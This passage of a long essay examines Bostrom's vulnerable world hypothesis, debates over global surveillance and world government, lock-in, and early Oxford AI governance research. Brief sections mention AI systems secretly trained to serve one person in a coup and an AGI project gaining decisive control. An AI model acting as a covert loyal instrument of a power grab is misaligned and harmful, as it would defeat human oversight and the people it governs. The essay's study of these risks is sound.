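Bostrom and van der Merwe (2021) adapted the paper for the online magazine Aeon as *How Vulnerable is the World?* The question in the essay's summary is how far we would go to stop a technology "capable of wiping out human civilisation". This sounds worse than the paper's threshold, the death of 15% of the world's population, and makes drastic measures look easier to justify.

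According to a passage that Mind Matters (2021) reprinted, some people will always choose a destructive act, so any "sufficiently easy" tool of mass destruction is almost certain to devastate civilization. The passage keeps the condition that the tool be easy enough, which matters because a weapon that only a few specialists could make would probably go unused. The essay also counts extortionists in the apocalyptic residual, though punishment might deter many of them.

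There seems to be no opinion poll on any of this. A discussion of the paper on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, received 62 points, a modest score there. One commenter predicted that whoever ran such a surveillance system would use it to entrench their own power and persecute racial minorities and gay people, perhaps in the name of protecting children. People who join such threads are not a representative sample of the public, and the laughter in Vancouver is even weaker evidence of public opinion.

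Even a careful critic could overlook Bostrom's qualifications. A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complained that it treated Bostrom's thought experiment as a plan. Its author, Maxwell, conceded that he had been "a little sloppy" and agreed that Bostrom's case is only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it.

### Do emergency powers ever end?

Liberal critics can accept that Bostrom offers only one reason among others for more surveillance and still think he underrates the reasons against it. The most familiar of these is that governments seldom give back the powers they take in a crisis. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States Congress passed the Patriot Act and gave sixteen of its surveillance provisions an expiry date. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent, and the other two lapsed only in 2020.

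Bostrom's best answer is that a black ball might create a permanent emergency. If anyone could make a deadly germ and no defence existed, it would be foolish to stop the monitoring after ten years merely because the law had set a date. This answer works if the danger is real, but a false alarm would be very hard to expose. Ten years without an attack would look the same to the public whether the police had stopped a thousand attackers or there had never been any. Officials could claim success either way, and any evidence to the contrary would be secret.

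Surveillance powers that outlive their purpose are also becoming more dangerous. Bostrom told UnHerd that governments have been able to collect enormous amounts of information for decades, but could do little with most of it because an analyst had to read each person's emails. He expects AI to make them much better at tracking what people think and say. AI may therefore remove the protection that a shortage of analysts gave people against unrepealed surveillance laws.

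### Does being watched change people?

The French philosopher Michel Foucault used Bentham's prison, the model for Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, to argue that people who might be watched at any moment begin to police themselves. Bostrom knows this literature and discusses the "normalising gaze of surveillance" in a video from the Oxford Martin School, which housed one of his research programmes.

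In his 2016 paper "Chilling Effects", the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that fewer people visited Wikipedia's articles on terrorism-related subjects after the June 2013 revelations about American internet surveillance. Reading those articles was legal, and nobody had threatened the readers. The study measured web traffic, so it can't show why any individual stayed away, but it suggests that people avoid even lawful behaviour that might look suspicious.

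Bostrom could reply that his system need only look for acts that almost everyone condemns, but the people wearing the cameras can't see what the software is looking for. In his notes on the hypothesis, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) raises a possible solution, "provably beneficial surveillance", in which outsiders could verify that the monitoring serves only its agreed purpose.

This is easiest to imagine for a narrow task. A DNA supplier might check each order against an encrypted list of dangerous sequences and learn only whether there was a match, so honest customers would keep their research private. Doing the same with a camera in a kitchen would be much harder, because "suspicious" has no exact definition. A mathematical proof could show that the software follows its list, but not that the list contains the right things.

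Some critics think that universal surveillance could destroy the humanity it is meant to protect. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, draws on Hannah Arendt, who thought totalitarian governments wanted above all to change human nature and used the concentration camps to test whether they could. The chapter argues that anyone who loses access to political life has lost part of what it is to be human, and that permanently imposing this loss would fit Bostrom's own definition of an existential risk.

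Bostrom would agree about a permanent tyranny, but not that a surveillance system that leaves elections and courts in place would have to become one. Arendt's point is also awkward for transhumanists, who want to change human nature too. They can answer that they want each person to choose such changes freely, but that answer depends on people having somewhere to make unpopular choices without an official watching.

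### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The democratic objection is about who does the weighing. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (which aims at the greatest possible sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (which can put the far future ahead of people alive today). They say few people hold all three views. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. In another survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians.

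Cremer and Kemp also object to Bostrom's definition of existential risk. If humanity lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technological progress, the definition would count this as an existential catastrophe, just like a nuclear war that killed everybody. They suspect most people would find that absurd.

The possible size of the future population makes the problem worse. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than a hundred million times the present population. Almost any sacrifice would then seem worthwhile. Cremer and Kemp warn of "response risk", the danger that the field will recommend measures that do more harm than good.

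Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the vulnerable world paper. Bostrom set his threshold at the death of 15% of the people alive, and you don't have to be a transhumanist or a utilitarian to want to prevent that. The surveys are also weak evidence. A poll of transhumanists doesn't show what people who study extinction believe, and no moral theory has majority support among philosophers, so none would count as representative. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may still be correct.

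Their objection is much stronger when applied to the trade-off. In the earlier example of a standby surveillance system, the acceptable risk of someone seizing it depended on how much worse tyranny is than devastation. Scientists might one day estimate the chance of a seizure, but no expert can tell a Kenyan farmer or a Polish nurse how much worse tyranny would be for them. Cremer and Kemp want the public to deliberate about such questions, and want researchers to study what could cause a catastrophe separately from what would make a future good. Bostrom remarks that a single dominant superpower would in theory be enough, which leaves no room for that deliberation.

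Democracy might not produce the answer liberals hope for, though. If Bostrom is right that a frightened public would support jailing large numbers of innocent people, the public could choose harsher measures than philosophers would, and liberals would need rights that a majority can't vote away.

Émile Torres shares much of Bostrom's fear but argues more sharply against longtermism. Torres titled a 2019 Nautilus article "Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready", which is a more confident claim about the danger than any in Bostrom's paper. Two years later, in the Aeon essay "Against Longtermism", Torres cited Bostrom's interest in worldwide surveillance as an example of the extreme measures that an immense imagined future can seem to excuse.

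The best reply is that longtermism also gives people a reason to oppose such a system. Someone who cares only about the next fifty years might accept a surveillance state to prevent a plague, but a longtermist would also count the harm that state could do over the next million years if it could never be removed.

### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has cited the paper as an argument for world government, but he thinks the argument is dangerous. In *Part II*, a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, the host Peter Robinson read out a sentence he attributed to Bostrom, which stated without any condition that nuclear weapons, pandemics and similar threats require "effective global governance".

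Thiel said that, by Bostrom's argument, we need effective global government and "extremely effective global policing", and that stopping dangerous AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He linked this to the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christian prophecy expects before the end of the world. Two novelists around 1900 imagined an Antichrist who rules the world, but neither explained convincingly how he took power. Thiel thinks the Antichrist would frighten people with talk of Armageddon and then offer them peace and safety. He fears a world state because nothing outside it could check it, and compared it to "East Germany with no escape".

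Thiel's summary gets two things wrong. He said Bostrom's world government would stop people from developing dangerous technologies, but Bostrom thought effective policing and global governance would make it safe to continue research. Thiel also said it would force people not to have "too diverse a set of views", but the paper is about diverse motives, especially those of the few people who want mass destruction, and Bostrom thought changing motives would help only a little.

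Thiel concluded that we should be "way more worried about the Antichrist" than about Armageddon, because nobody worries about the Antichrist. This doesn't follow, since people may neglect a danger because it is unlikely. His premise is also false. Caplan and Hanson had worried about a world state for years, and Bostrom listed a repressive world government among the existential risks in 2002.

Thiel returned to the theme in a 2025 interview with the *New York Times*. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes him saying that the Antichrist would take over by talking about "existential risk nonstop". In d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, Thiel calls a one-world state another type of "bad singularity". According to Arc, he made a similar claim in four lectures in San Francisco. These later remarks attack talk of existential risk in general and don't single out Bostrom's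 paper. There is no sign that any other prominent technology investor has used the paper to call for a world government.

Thiel says he wants a third way between Armageddon and the Antichrist, but he has described it only loosely. He would keep some globalization and have people who distrust free trade negotiate the treaties, but this would do nothing about a germ that one person could make. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sympathetically reconstructs the reasoning behind his wider view. It argues that people fight over a fixed pool of resources when there is no growth, and that AI looks like the only likely source of growth in the near future, so we should accept more risk from new technology. Bostrom accepts part of this argument, and told the TED audience that a general halt to technological progress was neither feasible nor desirable.

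## Where do Oxford philosophers disagree about centralization and lock-in?

The Oxford researchers never agreed that a world state was desirable, although Thiel's warnings suggest that everyone who talks about existential risk wants one. Most of the researchers feared lock-in, but some expected a central authority to cause it and others hoped one could prevent it.

### What lock-in means

Lock-in is a state in which institutions or values become fixed for a very long time and can no longer be corrected. An old law isn't locked in if a parliament can still repeal it. Lock-in can also be good, since a ban on slavery that nobody could ever undo would count.

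*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes every existential catastrophe as a kind of lock-in, in which humanity gets "locked into a bad set of futures". Extinction leaves a world without humans, an unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia leaves a civilization with little or no value.

The EA Forum summarises Toby Ord's three types of dystopia, which differ in how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, and Bostrom's world of minds that work but never enjoy anything might be an example. In an enforced dystopia, a few people impose their will on the rest. In a desired dystopia, most or all of the inhabitants want the world they have, perhaps because they share a mistaken morality and can't see what they have lost.

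A regime can be an existential catastrophe without lasting forever. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord's test is whether entering the regime was "a crucial negative turning point" that closed off nearly all of humanity's chances. A tyranny that lasted three hundred years could be an existential catastrophe if it left people too poor and ignorant to rebuild, while one that lasted a thousand years but left them able to recover would be a dark age.

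80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower than Bryan Caplan's 5%, because most long-lived regimes wouldn't be truly perpetual. By Ord's test, that isn't a sufficient reason, because a regime can end and still have destroyed humanity's long-term potential. Caplan's figure also covered any world tyranny that lasted a thousand years, so the two estimates are for slightly different risks.

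Past regimes changed partly because each generation of rulers reinterpreted what the last one wanted. In "AGI and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can, could remove this cause. An AI could store a regime's founders' instructions in many copies and repair any copy that differs from the rest. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of developing the same fault between checks, the chance that at least two have it is only about 0.03%. Such a system could still fail through war or bad design, but its instructions would not drift from one generation to the next.

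### Ord's long reflection

Ord argues that humanity should first reach "existential security", a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It can then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, on what he calls the long reflection, working out what sort of future would be best. Only after that should it try to achieve its potential.

He puts security first because of his estimates of the danger. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports his figures for the next century as one in ten for AI and roughly one in six for all existential risks together, including dystopia. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. In the book, engineered pandemics get about one in thirty, while dystopia and several other dangers together get about one in fifty. On these figures, a catastrophic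 engineered pandemic looks likelier than a permanent tyranny, although the AI figure may include some tyrannies that AI makes possible.

These are judgments rather than measurements. Ord doesn't conclude from them that the world needs a single government. He thinks a politically uniform world with one point of control could raise the total risk, through totalitarianism or by locking in bad values. He would prefer only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, perhaps in a "constitution for humanity" with its own funding and means of enforcement.

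The long reflection requires that people be safe but also free to change their minds. An institution that keeps risk low for thousands of years has to be nearly permanent, so the reflection may come too late to alter it. This is a small problem for a ban on making deadly germs, which few people are likely to regret. But a rule about which kinds of artificial mind people may create could be a serious moral mistake, and the safest way to enforce it would be to make it hard to change.

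Another difficulty is timing, because anyone who builds a superintelligence in the next few decades will have to give it goals before any long reflection has taken place. Ord's partial answer is that people can act before they finish reflecting, but should avoid irreversible steps until they are confident about them. A developer racing a rival may not be able to wait that long.

### MacAskill's many societies

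William MacAskill, who founded effective altruism with Ord, worries more about people settling on one set of values too early. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, and that slavery might well have survived into the industrial age. He also describes ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Han dynasty favoured Confucianism, which then shaped the state for about two thousand years. Nobody had shown that Confucianism was the best of the schools, and MacAskill thinks the values that prevail next may be no better tested.

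MacAskill therefore wants a "morally exploratory world", in which many societies try different ways of living, people can speak freely and move between them, and better ideas can spread. New cities could experiment with unusual laws. Max More and Robin Hanson valued something similar in competition, but MacAskill wants it because people may be wrong about morality, not mainly because markets use information well.

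He concedes that the plan is paradoxical, because avoiding a wider lock-in requires permanent rules that stop any society from conquering the others or closing its borders. Those rules would need an enforcer. Variety among societies also doesn't, by itself, protect against a pathogen that one careless country could release.

MacAskill's later work is at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford that he helped to found. In his 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, he argues that people who worry about the long term have paid too much attention to survival. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of the value it could, removing all extinction risk would add 2 percentage points of the best possible value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 points (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

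The arithmetic depends on the 10%, which is an assumption about how hard a really good future is to achieve. If survivors would reach 90% of the possible value without help, the comparison reverses, and preventing extinction adds 18 points while improving the future adds 8. MacAskill also has to show that people today can affect how good the distant future will be, which is harder to establish than their ability to destroy it.

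His colleagues at Forethought have studied how one group might take control. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. AI systems could do that work instead, and their makers might secretly train them to be loyal to one person.

### A world government with an expiry date

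Although MacAskill's circle fears concentrated power, Forethought has published advice on designing a possible world government. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from an argument like Bostrom's, that the first project to build AGI might soon gain a decisive strategic advantage. The people in charge of the project would also decide what its systems obey, so what happened next would be "the project's choice".

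Forethought suggests three ways to make this outcome less bad. It prefers governments to companies, because corporate rules are not designed for political power and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. It prefers several governments to one, since the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. It also wants the arrangement to be explicitly interim, with a date for renegotiation, because people would design a better world government after more thought and with help from AI.

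The most disputable choice in Forethought's proposal is to give control to a coalition of democracies instead of all countries. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people gives a say to 10⁸ times as many people, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion gives a say to only about ten times as many. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

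The first comparison is a reasonable way to measure protection against one person's eccentric wishes, but a poor measure of fairness, because the billions left out live mostly in poorer countries and would want different things from a project that controlled the world economy. Forethought wants them to receive large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty, partly because frightened governments might otherwise steal the AI or bomb the facilities. But a project that could disarm everyone could also break those promises.

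Forethought also wants each member's share of the votes to be weighted and then fixed. Under one vote per person, a country could seize power by creating digital citizens. If its digital population doubled every month, a million would become about a billion in ten months. Fixed shares would prevent this, but Forethought admits that they could become very unfair as real populations change.

Forethought calls all of this advice "weakly held". It says only that the danger of an accidental world government makes these features more attractive, and it does not recommend the project overall.

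### Armstrong on surveillance and world government

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at FHI, thought in the early 2010s that people would probably fail to prevent mass surveillance and should bargain for its benefits. His Practical Ethics blog post *Enlightened surveillance?* lists some of them, including less crime, fewer police, and smaller armies (since states could see each other's forces). He also expected "less chance of private Armageddon", and thought surveillance might be the only way to stop one person from releasing an engineered germ.

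The essay that followed, Armstrong's (2013) *Life in the fishbowl* for Aeon, was longer and better known. In the Gizmodo excerpt, he argues that recordings would help people too frightened to report abuse, because they could complain once they were out of the abuser's reach. He also argues that police would need fewer powers to search and question people, because recordings would settle most cases, and that doctors could quarantine a few infected people instead of closing airports. The Lowy Institute's *Privacy falls, freedom rises* quotes another passage, in which he suggests letting dangerous research continue and watching for misuse "instead of blanket bans". Bostrom later made the same argument about science in a vulnerable world.

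Armstrong's essay was less of an endorsement than it sounds. He wrote that he "would never argue" that the benefits outweigh the possible downsides. A reply in the comments on the earlier post, evidently his, says that he had never advocated total surveillance, and that refusing to discuss its attractions would leave people unprepared when they gradually accepted it for its conveniences.

In a follow-up on Practical Ethics, he put no trust in privacy laws, because the governments that enforce them also do the spying. He wanted people to film the police, put cameras in boardrooms, end the war on drugs (since a watched society would catch every user) and track who looks at their data. David Brin, unsurprisingly, praised the list in the comments, since it is largely a more detailed version of reciprocal transparency. It therefore faces the same objection, that the powerful have little reason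 to share what they see.

Armstrong considered surveillance-enabled totalitarianism "the big risk", but offered the reassurance that, as far as he could tell, no democracy had become totalitarian through mass surveillance. That record covers a few decades in which software could not interpret camera footage, so it is weak evidence about systems that can.

The LessWrong post *Singleton* is almost certainly Armstrong's, since its author writes from inside the FHI community, refers to his own earlier warnings about the pursuit of efficiency, and compares political forecasts with forecasts about AI, which Armstrong had studied. He thinks a world government would reduce most large existential risks but could become a stable tyranny, so whether to promote one depends on how likely tyranny is. By his modest standard, a singleton is acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy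 today.

His first impressions from history were fairly hopeful. Dictatorships seemed unstable, the years after a violent change of government seemed the most dangerous, and severe declines seemed unlikely after a few generations of leaders. He asked for historians to test this, and for separate models of things such as how repression ends when revolution is impossible. He admitted that the best evidence doesn't exist, because nobody has seen a large, recent democracy cut off from the rest of the world. Tokugawa Japan largely closed itself off for over two centuries, but it was never a democracy.

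He also warned against arguing too early about a singleton's ideal features. Suppose a singleton would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and an open one would have a 4% chance of becoming a tyranny, while a secretive one would have a 7% chance. If extinction and tyranny are equally bad, both are worth having, so openness doesn't affect whether to build one. It would if the secretive one had a 15% chance, because then only the open one would be worth having. A commenter on *Singleton* replied that openness is still relevant to anyone already pushing for a singleton. That is correct, since 3 percentage points is a large difference in the risk of permanent tyranny.

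Another commenter asked why a world government would handle disasters any better than existing governments, which often mismanage even predictable ones. Someone, apparently Armstrong, replied that many countries manage their forests well, while nobody manages fish in international waters well. But a government can divide a forest into plots and hold one company responsible for each, and it can't do that with fish, so the comparison may show only that fishing is hard to manage.

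Armstrong did not become an advocate of world government. In the comments on his surveillance ideas, he was still asking whether people should push for or against it.

He did see a way that part of a world government might arise without anyone seizing power. In *Football scandal shapes the future of a one world government*, published in Practical Ethics, he described a match-fixing network that spread its players, bets and servers over so many countries that no legal system could deal with it. He expected industries that lose money to such crime to press for a single worldwide legal system, a change he thought would "probably prove impossible to reverse".

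### Sandberg on trust

Anders Sandberg told Hughes's audience in 2008 that the risks of government were severe. During the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, he wrote on Practical Ethics that the main problem was reasonable doubt about whether anyone was overseeing the agencies properly, which secrecy made worse. His later post there, "Lying in the least untruthful manner", took its title from the phrase the US director of national intelligence had used to defend his misleading answer to a Senate committee. It argued that the new revelations mattered mostly because they exposed earlier denials as false, and that democracies and markets need people to trust officials and companies to an appropriate degree.

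Sandberg's point makes every proposal for a world institution harder, though he didn't propose one here. If officials may use a surveillance system only against plotters, that limit depends on their telling the truth about how they use it. Armstrong would respond by putting the officials under camera surveillance too. Carissa Véliz, another Oxford philosopher, rejects the idea that we must trade privacy for security. She argues that the two often rise or fall together, and cites the Shadow Brokers, hackers who published tools belonging to an American intelligence agency. In *The future of surveillance*, Ben Garfinkel (2018) argued that better technical methods might increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks.

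### Changing people instead

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who directed Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, thought institutions and surveillance would not be enough. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that it is much easier to harm people than to help them. A driver can kill a dozen pedestrians in a moment but will rarely have the chance to save a dozen lives. Science increases our power to do both, so one malicious person can do more harm, but human sympathy still works best in small groups of people who know one another.

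Persson and Savulescu conclude that liberal democracies may have to watch their citizens more closely, and they doubt that anyone has a right to privacy strong enough to forbid it. In the long run they want "moral enhancement", meaning drugs or other biological ways to make people more altruistic and fair. They admit that no reliable method exists. In a 2008 paper they suggested that a safe one should probably be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water.

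Savulescu and Persson's most extreme idea is a thought experiment, the "God Machine", which monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone intends to do something terrible, such as murder. The would-be murderer changes his mind and never knows why. Unlike Bostrom's freedom tag, the machine needs no police. The philosopher John Harris objected to moral enhancement in general because he thinks goodness has no value without the freedom to do wrong. They reply that people keep their freedom in every other matter, and that preventing murder is worth the loss.

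Besides Harris's objection about the individual, there is a political one. Bostrom's arithmetic suggested that making people somewhat kinder would do little about a weapon that one person could use, so moral enhancement would have to reach nearly everyone on Earth. Only an authority with worldwide power could make it compulsory, and that authority would control what people are able to want. If its idea of virtue included obedience, nobody would be left to object, and the result could be a desired dystopia. Persson and Savulescu recognise a related difficulty, that the people who design and administer moral enhancement will be as flawed as everybody else.

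### Drexler's shared gains

Eric Drexler proposed a way to cooperate without a ruler. In *Engines of Creation*, he wanted democracies to get ahead and build defensive shields. At Oxford, he emphasised that advanced AI could make everyone so much richer that fighting over shares would be foolish. He called this goal "Paretotopia", after the economic concept of Pareto optimality.

Suppose two powers each have 100 units of wealth and value every tenfold increase equally. They can share everything equally or fight, in which case the winner takes all and the loser keeps 10. With a total of 200 to divide, a power would prefer to fight if it were more than 77% sure of winning. If AI multiplied the total by a hundred, to 20,000, it would have to be more than 91% sure, because losing would leave it with 10 instead of 10,000, while winning would still only double its share.

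Extra wealth matters less as a country gets richer, but military power is relative, and a state twice as strong as its neighbour may be able to take everything. Drexler therefore wants countries to use their new productive capacity for weapons and sensors that defend without threatening, and to exchange only the information needed to prove that they do. Like the shields he proposed earlier, this works only if defence is feasible.

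Drexler's FHI report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) challenges another step in the argument for a singleton. Bostrom often wrote of superintelligence as one agent with goals. Drexler thinks developers could instead produce many specialised AI services, including services that improve AI, without any single system having goals of its own. People would still decide how to use the services, so no machine need take over. But a government that owned the best services could still try to dominate other governments.

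### How Bostrom moved

Bostrom first worried that no authority could stop dangerous technologies, but already in 2005 he compared a singleton to putting all one's eggs in one basket. By late 2023 he also worried that people might become so afraid of AI that they would ban it permanently, which he told UnHerd was unlikely but possible and "very bad". He still wanted people to be slightly more concerned about the risks than they were.

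Bostrom also gave a reason for wanting AI before other dangerous technologies. If biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI arrive in that order, humanity has to survive three separate dangers, but a good superintelligence might handle the other two. Suppose, as an invented example, that each carries a 10% risk. Facing all three would then carry a total risk of about 27%, compared with 10% if AI came first and handled the others. The advantage disappears if hurrying raises the risk from AI to 30%. Bostrom acknowledged that people need time to prepare. He did not say how the superintelligence would protect people from engineered germs and nanotechnology. If it did so by stopping anyone from making them, it would look a lot like the authority he had been discussing since the 1990s.

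Bostrom's 2025 working paper "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI" considers a much less centralised arrangement. Companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and funds anywhere in the world could buy shares in them. International agreements would make it harder for the host government to seize the companies or cheat foreign owners. Bostrom compares this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and with a joint laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. He thinks open investment is practical if AGI is close, because it uses existing property rights and company law, but he doesn't claim it is ideal.

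The plan would spread the gains more widely than a national programme, and foreign shareholders would give other countries a reason not to attack. But shares go to people with savings, and the richest tenth of adults own about three quarters of the world's wealth, so the plan would satisfy the common good principle only with extra measures, such as giving shares away. The host government would also keep its army, so it could still take over the company when the company mattered most.

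Bostrom's 2026 paper "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" moves further from his early emphasis on caution. In it, he considers when to launch a superintelligence if only people already alive count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive will eventually die without better medicine. If people have 40 years left on average and could expect 1,400 after a successful launch, launching at once is better than never launching unless the chance of disaster is above about 97%. Waiting is often better than either, since safety work lowers the risk. He suggests moving quickly to the threshold of superintelligence and then pausing briefly. This is almost the reverse of his argument about astronomical waste, which put safety far ahead of speed. But he examines only one moral viewpoint in the paper, so it doesn't show that he has abandoned the earlier one.

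Bostrom mostly changes his recommendations in these later papers, without withdrawing the vulnerable world hypothesis or his prediction that a singleton will probably form. In 2002 he wanted a coalition to be ready to use force against a reckless state, while in 2025 he was looking for rules that shareholders and governments might accept within a few years.

### Would a temporary authority stay temporary?

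Several of these proposals rely on an authority that completes its task and then lets people choose again. Ord's strategy depends on security institutions that leave open the questions the long reflection is meant to decide. *Singleton* describes a democratic world government as probably "no more than a transitional state", and Forethought would give the agreement an expiry date.

Forethought's precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 under interim rules. The United States began with about 61% of the votes. After long negotiations, new rules that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40%. So a dominant country gave up control close to the planned schedule. But the United States needed other countries to join the network and send their calls through it, while a project with superintelligence might not need anyone else's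 cooperation.

Rome had a similar experience. For centuries it appointed dictators for up to six months in emergencies, and they gave the power back. Other magistrates and armed citizens could have resisted them if they had tried to keep it. Julius Caesar became dictator for life after his own soldiers had beaten his rivals.

Suppose a new technology brings a 20% chance of extinction over fifty years, and a central authority would cut that to 5%. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.1% chance that someone captures the authority permanently, and that tyranny and extinction are equally bad. If the authority dissolves after fifty years, the chance of capture is about 5%, so creating it is clearly worthwhile. If it lasts five hundred years, the chance is about 39%, and creating it was a mistake. With these numbers, people should create it only if they think the chance that it will last five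 hundred years is below about 29%.

An expiry date would probably work only if some members could enforce it. Several governments might each hold part of the key needed to give the AI new instructions, so that it stopped taking orders unless they all renewed the agreement. But a member that wanted to keep its advantage could then block any change by refusing to renew, and the authority could shut down when it was needed, such as during a plague.

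The other disagreement is over whether extinction or permanent tyranny is more likely. Ord's figures give more reason to risk a strong authority than Caplan's do, and neither set comes from observed cases. The danger of war may also be growing. Armstrong imagined that better 3D printing could let a town or a company build 20,000 combat drones and 10,000 cruise missiles in a day, which is close to Gubrud's fear about nanotechnology. He thought humanity might need to end all war quickly. Yet a world government set up in such a hurry would begin with an abrupt change, and *Singleton* argues from history that regimes tend to get worse after changes of that kind.

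There is little historical research on this question relative to its importance. *Singleton* appealed to social scientists to take over the subject. In its profile of stable totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours said it was not aware of anyone working on the risk full-time.

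## How did Oxford move from singleton theory to empirical research on AI governance?

The social scientists who joined FHI from 2017 mostly studied how governments and companies were competing over AI, and which agreements those rivals might keep, rather than the question of permanent tyranny. Bostrom and two collaborators had already moved in that direction with a short mathematical paper about an AI race with nobody in charge.

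### When does it pay to be careless?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, the result is a disaster.

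A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on "enmity". At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with enmity 1, capability can be anything from 0 to 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both begin at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8, so it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because the half of races it would have won anyway are now slightly more likely to end in disaster. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have reason to keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal. The race then ends in disaster half the time, though each team would have had the same even chance of winning if both had stayed completely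 safe.

At enmity 0.5, beating the rival is worth half as much, and neither team gains by giving up any safety at all. The general rule, up to a maximum of 1, is:

safety = highest possible capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

With five teams and enmity 1, safety falls to 0.2.

The surprising result concerns information. The table applies their formulas to two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1.

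| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak will take more risks. If every team's capability is public, the danger depends on the leader's margin. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by setting its own just below 0.2, which is better than certain defeat. So the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the rival could win only by dropping every precaution and would gain nothing by doing so. A narrower lead is more dangerous because it pushes the leader's safety level lower still.

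Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. They are less sure what to do about information, because keeping capabilities secret can also make trust harder to build.

The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, which give real companies other reasons to be careful. Nobody can observe "enmity" directly. Applying the formula would require surveys and case studies to find out how many serious competitors there are, how close they are to one another, and how hostile they feel.

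### Dafoe's agenda

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, set out such questions in a research agenda that he drafted in 2017 and published in August 2018. His group then had "almost a dozen" people, as he told 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, and GovAI's annual report for that year described the field as "in its infancy". (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, as the programme came to call itself.)

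Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, asks what a leading laboratory, its government and everyone else should do if the laboratory expects superhuman abilities in strategically important fields within six to 24 months. He lists four ways things could go catastrophically wrong: a totalitarian state that AI makes very hard to remove, war between great powers, AI that doesn't share human values, and a slow loss of value as competition forces everybody to give up what they care about. Bostrom and Hanson had already raised the last of these as a worry about evolution, and Dafoe brings it to political scientists.

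Bostrom's concept divided worlds into those with a singleton and those without, while Dafoe describes four strengths of international body. The weakest, which Dafoe thought almost certainly feasible, only sets safety standards. The next also checks compliance and authorises states to impose sanctions, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization do. A third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would own the dangerous technology and hold a monopoly on it, as the failed Baruch plan proposed for nuclear materials. Only the last two come close to a singleton, so a researcher can study the first two without taking a view on world government.

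He still takes up the larger question, asking whether one or several competitors could "stabilise" the world on their own and mentioning the desirable properties of a "candidate world hegemon". He also writes that safety may require centralised control, or "extensive surveillance of AI projects with ready ability to shut them down", though a cooperative multipolar world might manage without them. But he places the design of ideal institutions in what he calls the least developed part of the agenda, and advises recruiting experts on constitutions for it instead of trying to reinvent good government.

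Much more of the agenda concerns when rivals cooperate. Dafoe expected an agreement to be more likely if both sides see a grave shared danger, trust each other, agree on what counts as compliance, can check it quickly, would have time to react to cheating, and have little to gain from cheating. He thought AI looked worse than other fields on most of these conditions but possibly better on the first. He hoped that technical research could improve checking and give each side more time to react.

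### What the centre's researchers found

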